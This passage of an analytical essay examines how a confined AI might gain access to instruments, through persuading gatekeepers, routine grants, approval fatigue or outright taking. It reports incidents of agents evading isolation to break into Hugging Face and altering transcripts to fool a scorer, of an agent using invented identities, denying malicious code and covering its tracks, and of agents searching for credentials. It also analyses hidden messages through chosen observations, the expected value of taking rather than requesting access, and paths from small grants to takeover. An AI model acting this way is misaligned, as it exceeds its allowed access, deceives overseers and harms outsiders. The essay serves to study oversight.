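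The warden also made people more cautious with honest AIs, whose success rate dropped by 8.6 points. In the file-access decision, these people usually offered something narrower, such as uploading particular files, instead of refusing outright. Offering the research AI a fixed list of steps instead of control of the robot would be a similar compromise.

But a warden, like other automatic monitors, may miss a single polite request for a robot. The participants were also paid to act out a scenario and had no real files or careers at risk.

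### Whether a gatekeeper would be harder to persuade

Participants in most persuasion studies do not know the AI's goal, whereas a gatekeeper at least knows that the AI might have goals of its own. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, measured how much such knowledge helps people resist persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, and by 13.1 with a label saying they were talking to an AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the view it would promote and its orders to hide this purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

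The drug company does not know whether its AI has hidden aims, or what they are, so it cannot give its staff such a specific warning, but it can give a general one. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that people can instruct language models to persuade and to give selective information, and found that it offers some protection. A general warning is unlikely to remove the effect completely, because even the exact disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study only halved it.

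Training staff to recognise manipulation may help less than it seems. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies of 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it. The training made them better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most evidence on such training comes from posts and articles rather than conversations.

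Gatekeepers can also consult colleagues, and a company can require two signatures. As an illustration, if each signatory agreed 30.4% of the time, as the participants with a warden did, and they decided independently, both would sign about 9% of the time. If either could approve the request alone, at least one would do so about 52% of the time, so adding gatekeepers can make a company less safe. People who work together and hear the same arguments do not decide independently, which would bring both figures closer to 30%.

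AI's persuasive effect also fades with time. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Waiting a month before approving a request would therefore remove some of the AI's influence on the decision, though the company would lose a month of work. A true reason for wanting the robot would still be true after the wait. If the company doesn't wait, the fading hardly matters, because the AI needs a gatekeeper's agreement only once and the robot stays connected until someone decides to disconnect it.

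### Months of contact

Most of these experiments involve one short conversation between strangers, whereas staff may talk to a boxed AI every day for months. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) argues that a misaligned system inside an AI company could use such contact to build trust and gradually win wider access. The paper acknowledges that models had not yet carried out sophisticated attacks of this kind in real settings.

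The best evidence on prolonged contact suggests a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. Other participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation with the chatbot at the end of the study, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

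The chatbot had few chances to persuade. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, it never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people it was supposed to influence. If it affected only the other 60%, its effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

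The research AI would not have this shortage of opportunities, because staff ask it about the kidney study all day and the robot is part of the subject. It also would not need to hide that it wanted the robot, since an honest AI would ask for it openly. Its situation is therefore closer to the single open conversation, except that it can return to the question whenever new results make the robot relevant. The experiment is evidence against the idea that months of contact would steadily weaken a gatekeeper's resistance. It provides less evidence about attachment, because people used the chatbot for practical tasks and the researchers measured political opinions, not loyalty to the AI.

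The gatekeeper's own interests probably matter more than any of this. Participants in the political studies gained nothing by agreeing with the AI, but the head of research would save three and a half months. Professional caution should make a gatekeeper harder to persuade than a paid participant in the same conversation, while the value of the robot should make the request easier to approve. No existing study measures both effects together, so it is uncertain whether the gatekeeper would be easier or harder to persuade overall, and by how much.

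### An experiment with real gatekeepers

In a direct test, the organisers would recruit people who already approve equipment or network connections in laboratories. The participants would work with an AI on a real project for several weeks and keep their usual forms, colleagues and right to refuse. At some point, the AI would ask for an instrument that the project could use. The organisers would have secretly replaced the connection with a harmless dummy, and would explain this to the participants afterwards.

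The organisers would randomly assign gatekeepers to three groups. In the first, the AI would put one true sentence on the usual form and say no more. In the second, it would argue for the request, using only statements that the organisers had checked. In the third, it would have a hidden goal of getting wider access than the project needed, and could argue as it liked within ethical limits. Half of each group would receive a warning in advance. The organisers would record who approved the request, how much access they gave and whether they attached conditions.

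The experiment would need about 170 gatekeepers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 45% to 60%. Testing three ways of asking, each with and without a warning, would require six groups, or about 1,020 people. That is far fewer than in the political studies, but laboratory gatekeepers are much harder to recruit than people who answer online surveys.

The group that received only a one-sentence request would be the most informative. If few of them approved it but many more people approved after an argument, the premise that people would consent would depend on the AI's ability to persuade, and limiting what it could say would be a useful defence. If most of the group approved the one-sentence request, the premise would hold for that instrument even if the AI were not persuasive.

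## Access given by routine or taken without asking

Few AI systems in 2026 have to ask a gatekeeper for access as the research AI does. Developers and customers connect them to email, code, payment cards and laboratory equipment before the work starts, usually because this access makes the system worth paying for. A critic could therefore object that the argument about instruments assumes a confined AI whose keepers consider each request, an arrangement that hardly anyone has set up.

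### The proposal for AI that only advises

One early alternative to confinement was an AI that would have no use for instruments. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's institute for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. It displays a route and leaves the driver to decide. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts the example for separate discussion.

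Karnofsky thought a much more general AI could work the same way. Both a tool and an agent would calculate which action best achieves some goal, given the available data. The agent would then carry out the action, while the tool would only report it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. In the drug study, a tool would recommend testing the forty compounds on cultured cells and stop there. The premise of motive doesn't hold for a tool, because it has no aims that the robot would serve.

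Karnofsky also considered the reply that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of rival teams. He thought a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and would be unlikely to use a theory of safe AI even if one existed. He was writing about machines with general intelligence. Few companies then sold anything like an agent, but by 2026 selling agents was an ordinary business.

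Yudkowsky's answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, classed such tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles" and disputed the comparison with Google Maps, which searches among roads and scores them by a measure everyone understands, such as travel time. A general planner has to search among actions of every kind, including actions that affect people, and no simple measure covers everything people care about. A driver can see that a route goes the wrong way, but nobody can check every consequence of a plan with thousands of steps. The tool must therefore select which consequences to report, and doing this well requires a good model of what people would want to know, which involves most of the difficulty of making an agent safe.

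A tool might also recommend its own connection. *Tools want to become agents* describes hypothetical operators who ask for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. One of those resources is the AI itself, and it may be the most capable one they have. The best plan could then be to run the AI as an agent. In the drug study, a system with no aims could recommend connecting the robot because that is the correct answer to a question about the fastest method. The company could ask for plans that leave the AI out, but those plans would be slower.

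Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would outcompete tools even if the tools were safer. An agent acts without waiting for a person, which is an economic advantage wherever speed matters. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that learns to choose actions can learn which data to collect, when to look something up and how long to think. A tool, like the research AI, can use only what people bring it.

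The second half of this argument has held up less well than the first. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action, but they did not remain tools for long. OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers in June 2020, and within a few weeks somebody had apparently connected it to a command line to see if it could work by itself. A language model that only answers questions becomes an agent when someone adds a program that carries out its answers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

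Commercial pressure, which Vinge had expected to favour less restricted machines, can therefore lead people to grant an AI access without any manipulation. The head of research may connect the robot because a rival firm has already connected one.

### Agents that work through their users' accounts

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through whatever accounts a user connects. Fortune reported on 2 December 2026 that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, after launching them in September for those on more expensive plans. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half.

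In these cases the company proposes the connection and the user approves it. Users limit the agent's access by choosing which accounts to connect, but they approve a whole account rather than a particular message or purchase. Someone who connects their email so that an agent can book a dentist appointment has also let it write to their employer. Muse's users gave an AI more access than anyone in the persuasion experiments did, and they gave it after seeing a product they liked.

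Unlike the research AI, a personal agent was never confined. Its users are not overruling a security officer, and most probably don't think of themselves as gatekeepers. Their behaviour is good evidence that people will connect an AI to useful things by default, but weaker evidence about an organisation that has deliberately confined its AI.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a developer's computer and originally asked for permission before running most commands or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were accepting 93% of the requests. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

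A perfectly attentive person would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test whether people were paying attention or approving out of habit, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run.

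Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for people who had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught only six that the automated check missed, so adding a human veto would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers had no real projects to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also benefits from showing that manual approval works badly, since business customers who adopted the automated check completed about 25% more code changes. But even people three times as careful as the testers would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

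People are more critical of an agent's plans than of its requests to take single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of requests to carry out a single action. The research AI's original request resembles a plan, because the head of research reads one form once and has time to think about it. If the company then required a technician to approve every round of robot work, those approvals would soon resemble approvals of single actions.

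Suppose a misaligned AI needed to get one harmful step past the technician in each of five rounds. If the decisions were independent, a technician who caught 17% of such steps would catch at least one of the five about 61% of the time. If the technician caught 5%, that chance would fall to about 23%, though the company's form would still show that a person had approved everything.

Users also approve commands in advance, before the agent has come up with them, so that it no longer has to ask. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some time switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about commands of a certain kind. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

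In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so in most cases the gatekeeper is now another AI. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision. A human gatekeeper who read only the proposed actions would be similarly hard to persuade, but the agent would also have difficulty giving that person information relevant to the decision.

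In early tests on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the automated check let 17% through. Usually it had flagged the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The check has also stopped requests that a tired person might have approved. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the check blocked Claude's choice of a role with full administrative control.

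### Laboratories, robots and hired workers

Scientists have already connected language models to robots much like the one in the drug study. In December 2023, Gabe Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described one such system, Coscientist, in *Nature*. They linked OpenAI's GPT-4 to a web search, equipment manuals, a program for running code and a robot that pipettes liquids into plates. They asked the system in ordinary English to carry out two well-known kinds of chemical reaction. Coscientist looked up suitable conditions, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's instructions, correcting one of its mistakes after consulting a manual.

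The chemists proposed this connection themselves to find out whether it would work. They chose the task and the chemicals, and people carried plates between machines. Nobody had to approve the model's decisions about the chemistry. The main limits were physical, because the robot could use only what someone had placed on its deck.

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported a larger project in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and had it look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 different mixtures, and the cost fell by 40%. Software checked that the laboratory could physically carry out each design. Staff prepared the chemicals, loaded the machines and monitored the system. They could hardly have judged every mixture too, since spending half a minute on each would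 have taken 300 hours.

The two companies had planned the connection before GPT-5 designed anything, so there was no request to examine for signs of a hidden purpose. Google DeepMind went further in December 2025, when it announced a materials laboratory in Britain that it would build around its Gemini models from the start. Because the AI in such a laboratory is connected by design, the staff only have to decide whether to disconnect it.

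The maker or buyer of a robot usually decides whether to connect an AI to it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, introduced in March 2025, turn camera images and spoken instructions into movements. A person sets the task, and separate controllers are meant to prevent collisions and excessive force. The person does not approve each movement, because having to do so would defeat the purpose of the robot.

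In Anthropic's Project Fetch, published in November 2025, two teams of employees with little experience of robotics tried to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team that had Claude's help got further and worked faster. Claude was especially useful for connecting the team's computers to the robot and its sensors. The employees asked for that help and ran the code themselves, so they could have stopped at any step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentioned "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" among the new models' results.

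An agent without a robot can sometimes hire a person to do physical tasks. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents search for people and pay them to do errands, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a place. The site's founder proposed connecting agents with workers, the agent's owner provides the money, and the worker can refuse the job. A reporter for *Wired* who signed up found mostly offers to publicise AI start-ups, so the site does not show that agents have much use for hired labour.

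A worker hired by an AI can refuse a task but has very little information to judge it by. Someone asked to carry a box across town sees only the errand, not the plan it belongs to. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes an older example, in which an OpenAI model thought of getting a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out programs. A boxed AI would need a connection and a budget to use a service for hiring people, but a company that granted both for ordinary purchases might not notice that it had also let the AI hire people to act for it.

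### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended them to have no internet access and, in these tests, no contact with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got around this isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and no employee had approved any of this access.

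Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

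The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it had exploited a particular program. Cotra had expected to find that the agents were stealing the answers, but they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task within hours. They believed, however, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

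Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked hopeless, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

The agents did sometimes wait for permission, but from one another rather than from a human. OpenAI quotes the reasoning of one agent that recognised the attack as "arguably unauthorized", and of another that intended to wait for a go-ahead from the agent coordinating it. When a third agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system, a message on the board told it to proceed and gave it six minutes.

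The agents sought access on a large scale only for a test score, as Omohundro would have expected, which supports the premise of motive. It is less clear that they came to do this by planning from their goals. OpenAI found that agents had probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. Some of what the agents did may therefore have been a learned habit.

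It was also not a treacherous turn. The agents altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, mostly in small and obvious tests, and they aimed to deceive the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026) notes in the summary version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they could have missed subtler cases.

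People were slow to understand what they had noticed. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the agents' activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 68 days after an agent left the first known message.

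OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. A reader suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for systems that were just trying very hard to complete a task. The two views are compatible, because an agent trying only to get a good score can still take access that nobody meant it to have, and Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion either way.

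### Smaller cases of taking access

Agents also take access without asking on a much smaller scale. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, instead of asking for permission, searched for other credentials that might work. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The agent's reasoning isn't hostile, so a monitor looking for bad intentions would find none.

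Anthropic has measured how often its models do something similar in a sandbox that it deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results from November 2026.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
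| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate for Mythos 5.2 is less than a twelfth of that for Mythos 5, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour without strengthening the sandbox. Some of the improvement may come from the newer model's greater suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic also weakened the sandbox to create the opportunity, so the figures do not measure the rate in ordinary use.

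Sometimes an AI gets access that nobody requested, granted or took. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes misconfigured tests in which this happened.

### When an AI would still need to ask

These facts show that an AI can reach the world without persuading a reluctant gatekeeper. Access can come from a product's design, a standing permission, a mistake or a break-in, and for most agents in 2026 a formal request would be an unusual way to get it. But the argument about instruments is only that a request is one possible route for a confined AI. Personal agents and laboratory models were never confined, so their histories cannot show that a confined AI could not gain access by asking.

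Access given by routine or taken without asking changes how much the argument depends on each premise. Consent looks easier to get than it did in the AI box games, because people have granted far more than a pipetting robot for the sake of convenience. Disguise matters less when nobody reads the request. Both premises matter most in organisations that confine an AI on purpose, such as an AI company holding back a new model or a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens.

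Better security could make requests more common in such places. Suppose, using the earlier invented figures, that the AI values access at 2.6 and being shut down at −10. If a request has a 30% chance of success and a 5% risk of shutdown, its expected value is 0.78 − 0.5 = 0.28. If taking the access without asking has a 50% chance of success and a 10% risk of shutdown, its expected value is 1.3 − 1 = 0.3, so the AI would do slightly better to take it. If the company fixes enough flaws to halve that chance of success, the expected value of taking the access falls to 0.65 − 1 = −0.35, and the AI would do better to ask.

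Honest AIs would ask for permission more often too. When Anthropic's automated check blocks an action, Claude either looks for a safer method or asks the user for approval, as most operators would want. A developer that trains its models not to take credentials they come across is also training them to ask a person, who may already have approved fifty other requests that day.

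## How an instrument could become influence over the world

When people grant an AI an instrument, they usually have one use for it in mind. The premise of conversion is that the AI could gain unintended influence by using the instrument in some other way. Whether this premise holds depends heavily on the instrument. With a thermometer, for example, even a shrewd AI with a gullible gatekeeper cannot do much.

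### Four grants compared

An AI could learn, change and reach different things with a read-only telescope feed, web access, a laboratory robot or a budget for hiring people.

| Grant | What the AI could learn | What it could change | Whom or what it could reach | What would remain after disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only telescope feed | the positions and brightness of stars | nothing | its operators, through its reports | what it has learned |
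| Web access | most of what people have published, perhaps including facts about its keepers | anything that websites let visitors change | people and software anywhere online | messages, accounts and files on other people's computers |
| Laboratory robot | how the compounds affect cells | the liquids and plates within reach of the arm | staff who handle the plates and use the results | plates and measurements |
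| Budget for hiring people | whatever a worker can see and report | whatever a worker can do and agrees to do | any place a worker can go | finished errands and spent money |

The telescope feed would give the AI little influence. The AI can use what it sees only in its answers to the operators, and the stars reveal nothing about the operators. A sensor pointed at people would be more useful. A camera in the company's canteen, for example, can't act on the world directly either, but it could show the AI which staff members trust each other, and so whom to approach first.

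The robot's measurements are its most important output because the company will act on them. An AI that preferred one compound for reasons of its own could choose tests that made this compound look good, and patients might then get the wrong drug. The AI could also try this by giving technicians written instructions, but they might notice that the tests favored the compound. The company would regain some of this protection if the robot also sent its raw readings to a chemist.

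Money is the most general of the four instruments because the AI could use it to obtain others. At $25 an hour, $1,000 buys 40 hours of a worker's time, and the worker brings a phone, a car and a bank account that the company never agreed to connect to the AI. But hiring is slow and leaves a record of payments, and a worker can refuse, ask awkward questions or call the police.

Web access is nearly as general and much faster. Many websites carry out requests automatically, so there may be nobody to refuse.

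### Requests for data send information out

The telescope feed is harmless partly because the AI cannot choose where the telescope points. If the operators let the AI choose one target each night from a list of 1,024 stars, each choice could carry 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and 100 nights could carry 1,000 bits. At five bits a letter, that is enough for a 200-letter message, which anyone who saw the schedule and knew the code could read.

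A hidden message has an effect only if somebody knows it is there and is willing to act on it. An AI that has never had contact with outsiders would find it hard to agree on a code with them. A telescope that the AI can steer gives it a new channel, but probably not much influence.

An AI with web access can send a message out in any page request, and the computer that receives the request may act on the message. The same is true of the "input-only access" in Yudkowsky's box games. Web standards distinguish requests that only fetch something from requests that change something, but nothing forces site owners to respect the distinction.

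Staff could stop the outgoing messages by downloading a fixed collection of pages and carrying it into the box. The AI would have no choice about which pages it received, so it could not use its choices to send information. This works for background reading but not for the drug study, in which the AI has to say what it wants to measure next. Giving the AI more control over its observations makes it a better researcher, but also lets it send more information out.

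### The AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools for the task. But in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

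Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not independent.

This agent found a public software project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the change. When another user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the change.

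Agents also sent files and messages to real people, and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm, and only narrowly.

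The institute gave several reasons to interpret the incident cautiously. No agent escaped from its sandbox, because the internet connection was deliberate. The institute had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do. It had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. The institute could not estimate how often agents would behave this way under other conditions.

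It is also unclear what the main agent believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent thought it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real" (GitHub is the website that hosts the project). But the agent still seems to have decided that the developers on the site were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by editing the notes Mythos 5 had kept on its earlier work and letting it continue in a simulation. They added up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four, the model said in most cases that an attack would do harm, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The model's stated beliefs therefore seem to have had little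 effect on what it did with its connection.

Opinions differ on how surprising the incident was. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, found the attacks unsurprising because the filters were off, but was surprised by the unrestricted connection. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, took the incident more seriously because agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Companies have not managed to prevent this behaviour despite enormous financial incentives to do so.

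Mitchell is right that people made the incident possible, but that is to be expected if the premise of conversion is true. The institute granted a connection for downloading tools, and an agent used it to invent people and write to strangers. The agents were not boxed and did not ask for the connection, so the incident is evidence only about conversion. It shows that an AI can use access granted for a useful purpose to make contact with the outside world that its operators did not intend. The contact gave the agent very little power, because the people it approached did not do what it wanted.

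Järviniemi and colleagues also investigated what stops such attacks. They ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that resembled the incident and examined the models' reasoning.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not go through with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
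| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 might score higher with a less restricted connection, while Opus 5.5 probably would not. An operator who looked only at the rates would miss this difference. The stated reasons are only a rough guide, because models often mixed them. The rates are also uncertain, because the newer Claude models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, and GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

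### Influence by small steps

*Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) describes a scenario in which an alien message contains an AI. Careful officials run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. They talk to it, because otherwise there would be no point in running it. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10% more computing capacity in return.

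Accepting the AI's offer of a cure seems rational, but the officials would then be trading with the AI, and Hippke and Learned saw "no clear limit" to this trade. The cure might be a set of plans for tiny robots that nobody understands, and the officials would have to decide whether to build and release them. The AI might make its next offer to a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer.

Extra computing capacity shows how small grants add up, although it is neither a sensor nor an effector. If each trade adds 10% to what the AI already has, eight trades more than double its capacity and fifty multiply it by about 117, even though the officials never approve an increase larger than 10%. They could prevent this by capping the total before the first trade. If the cap were twice the original capacity, they would have to refuse the eighth request.

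A limit is easier to keep if the officials can stop trading without losing what they have already gained. They could still use a drug recipe after switching the AI off, for example. But if a treatment needed the AI to adjust every patient's dose, switching it off would end the treatment, so the officials would be reluctant to do so even if they had become suspicious.

Risks can also add up across grants that are each small. Suppose each grant independently carries a 2% chance of serious misuse. Across 50 grants, the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A committee that considered each request separately could correctly judge each one to be 98% safe and still miss this combined risk.

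The risks are unlikely to be independent, because the same AI uses all the instruments. Suppose instead that 10% of AIs are misaligned and have a 20% chance of misusing each grant, while the rest never misuse one. Each grant still carries a 2% risk on average, but the chance of at least one misuse in 50 grants to the same AI is only about 10%, because 90% of AIs would misuse none of them.

Correlation makes misuse less likely to occur at all, but worse when it does. In both examples the average number of misuses is one. With independent risks, a company would rarely see more than three. In the correlated example, the misaligned AI misuses ten grants on average. It could also combine them in ways that a review of single requests might not anticipate. Fifty instruments form 1,225 pairs, and a budget and a connection that are each harmless might together let an AI do things that neither would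 allow alone.

In the correlated example, ten grants without misuse also lower the probability that the AI is misaligned, from 10% to about 1%. But a clean record would not be evidence against a planned treacherous turn, because an AI planning one would use the first ten instruments properly and wait for one worth misusing.

Withdrawing grants reduces the risk if misuse takes time. Suppose the 2% risk applies to an instrument that stays connected for a year, and is spread evenly over that year. If the company disconnects each instrument after two weeks, the risk per grant falls to about 0.08%, and the combined risk from 50 independent grants falls from 64% to about 4%. This reduction disappears if the AI can do what it wants in the first minute, and an AI that knows it has only two weeks has a reason to act sooner.

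Disconnecting an instrument does not undo what the AI has already done with it. In the institute's tests, later agents could still use the accounts and instructions that one agent left behind. GitHub and the institute had to remove the leftover material and notify the people the model had contacted.

Hippke and Learned argued that if the chance of escape in any single period is above zero, the AI will eventually be free. This follows if the chance stays the same and the experiment never ends. If the monthly chance starts at 2% and halves every month, the total chance of escape never rises above about 4%, however long the experiment runs. Improving the safeguards at that rate would be difficult, but the keepers could also end the experiment. Hippke and Learned considered the overall risk very small and strongly encouraged people to read any message that arrives.

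### Whether a small foothold could grow

An AI that can write to strangers has far less power than one that controls a country, but Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could go from one to the other with very little physical access. In his story about the flickering stars, the people inside the simulation need only an internet connection and outside laboratories that will make things for them.

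*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) contains an exchange from late 2008 about whether one AI could get far ahead of everyone else. Robin Hanson, an economist, thought that Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how much any producer depends on others. He called this mistake a dream of "autarky", or self-sufficiency. People imagine space colonies that need nothing from Earth and factories that make everything they use, he argued, although a self-sufficient town in Antarctica would be easier and nobody is in a hurry to build one. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade remain far ahead of them.

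Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968, decades before most people used them. If a head start in self-improving technology were enough to take over the world, this team should have had a good chance of doing so. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few brilliant insights and thousands of small ones from a large community.

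He also listed conditions that keep the winner of a technological race from getting too far ahead. Rivals copy information that leaks out, and common standards make that information easier to use. Firms that need each other's products share in each other's gains. In a system of "peace and property", winners seldom use their gains to do much harm to others.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI might not need the rest of the economy for long. He argued that nanotechnology would allow complete automation, because machines built at that scale behave more regularly and people would not have to walk around the factory floor. He suggested that if an AI were the only one with such technology, it might gain 10 units of what it wanted by trading and 1,000 by seizing control, so it would choose to take over. These figures are invented, and his conclusion depends on takeover yielding much more than trade.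 Hanson did not dispute that an AI in that position might take over, but he wanted an argument that any AI would ever be in that position.

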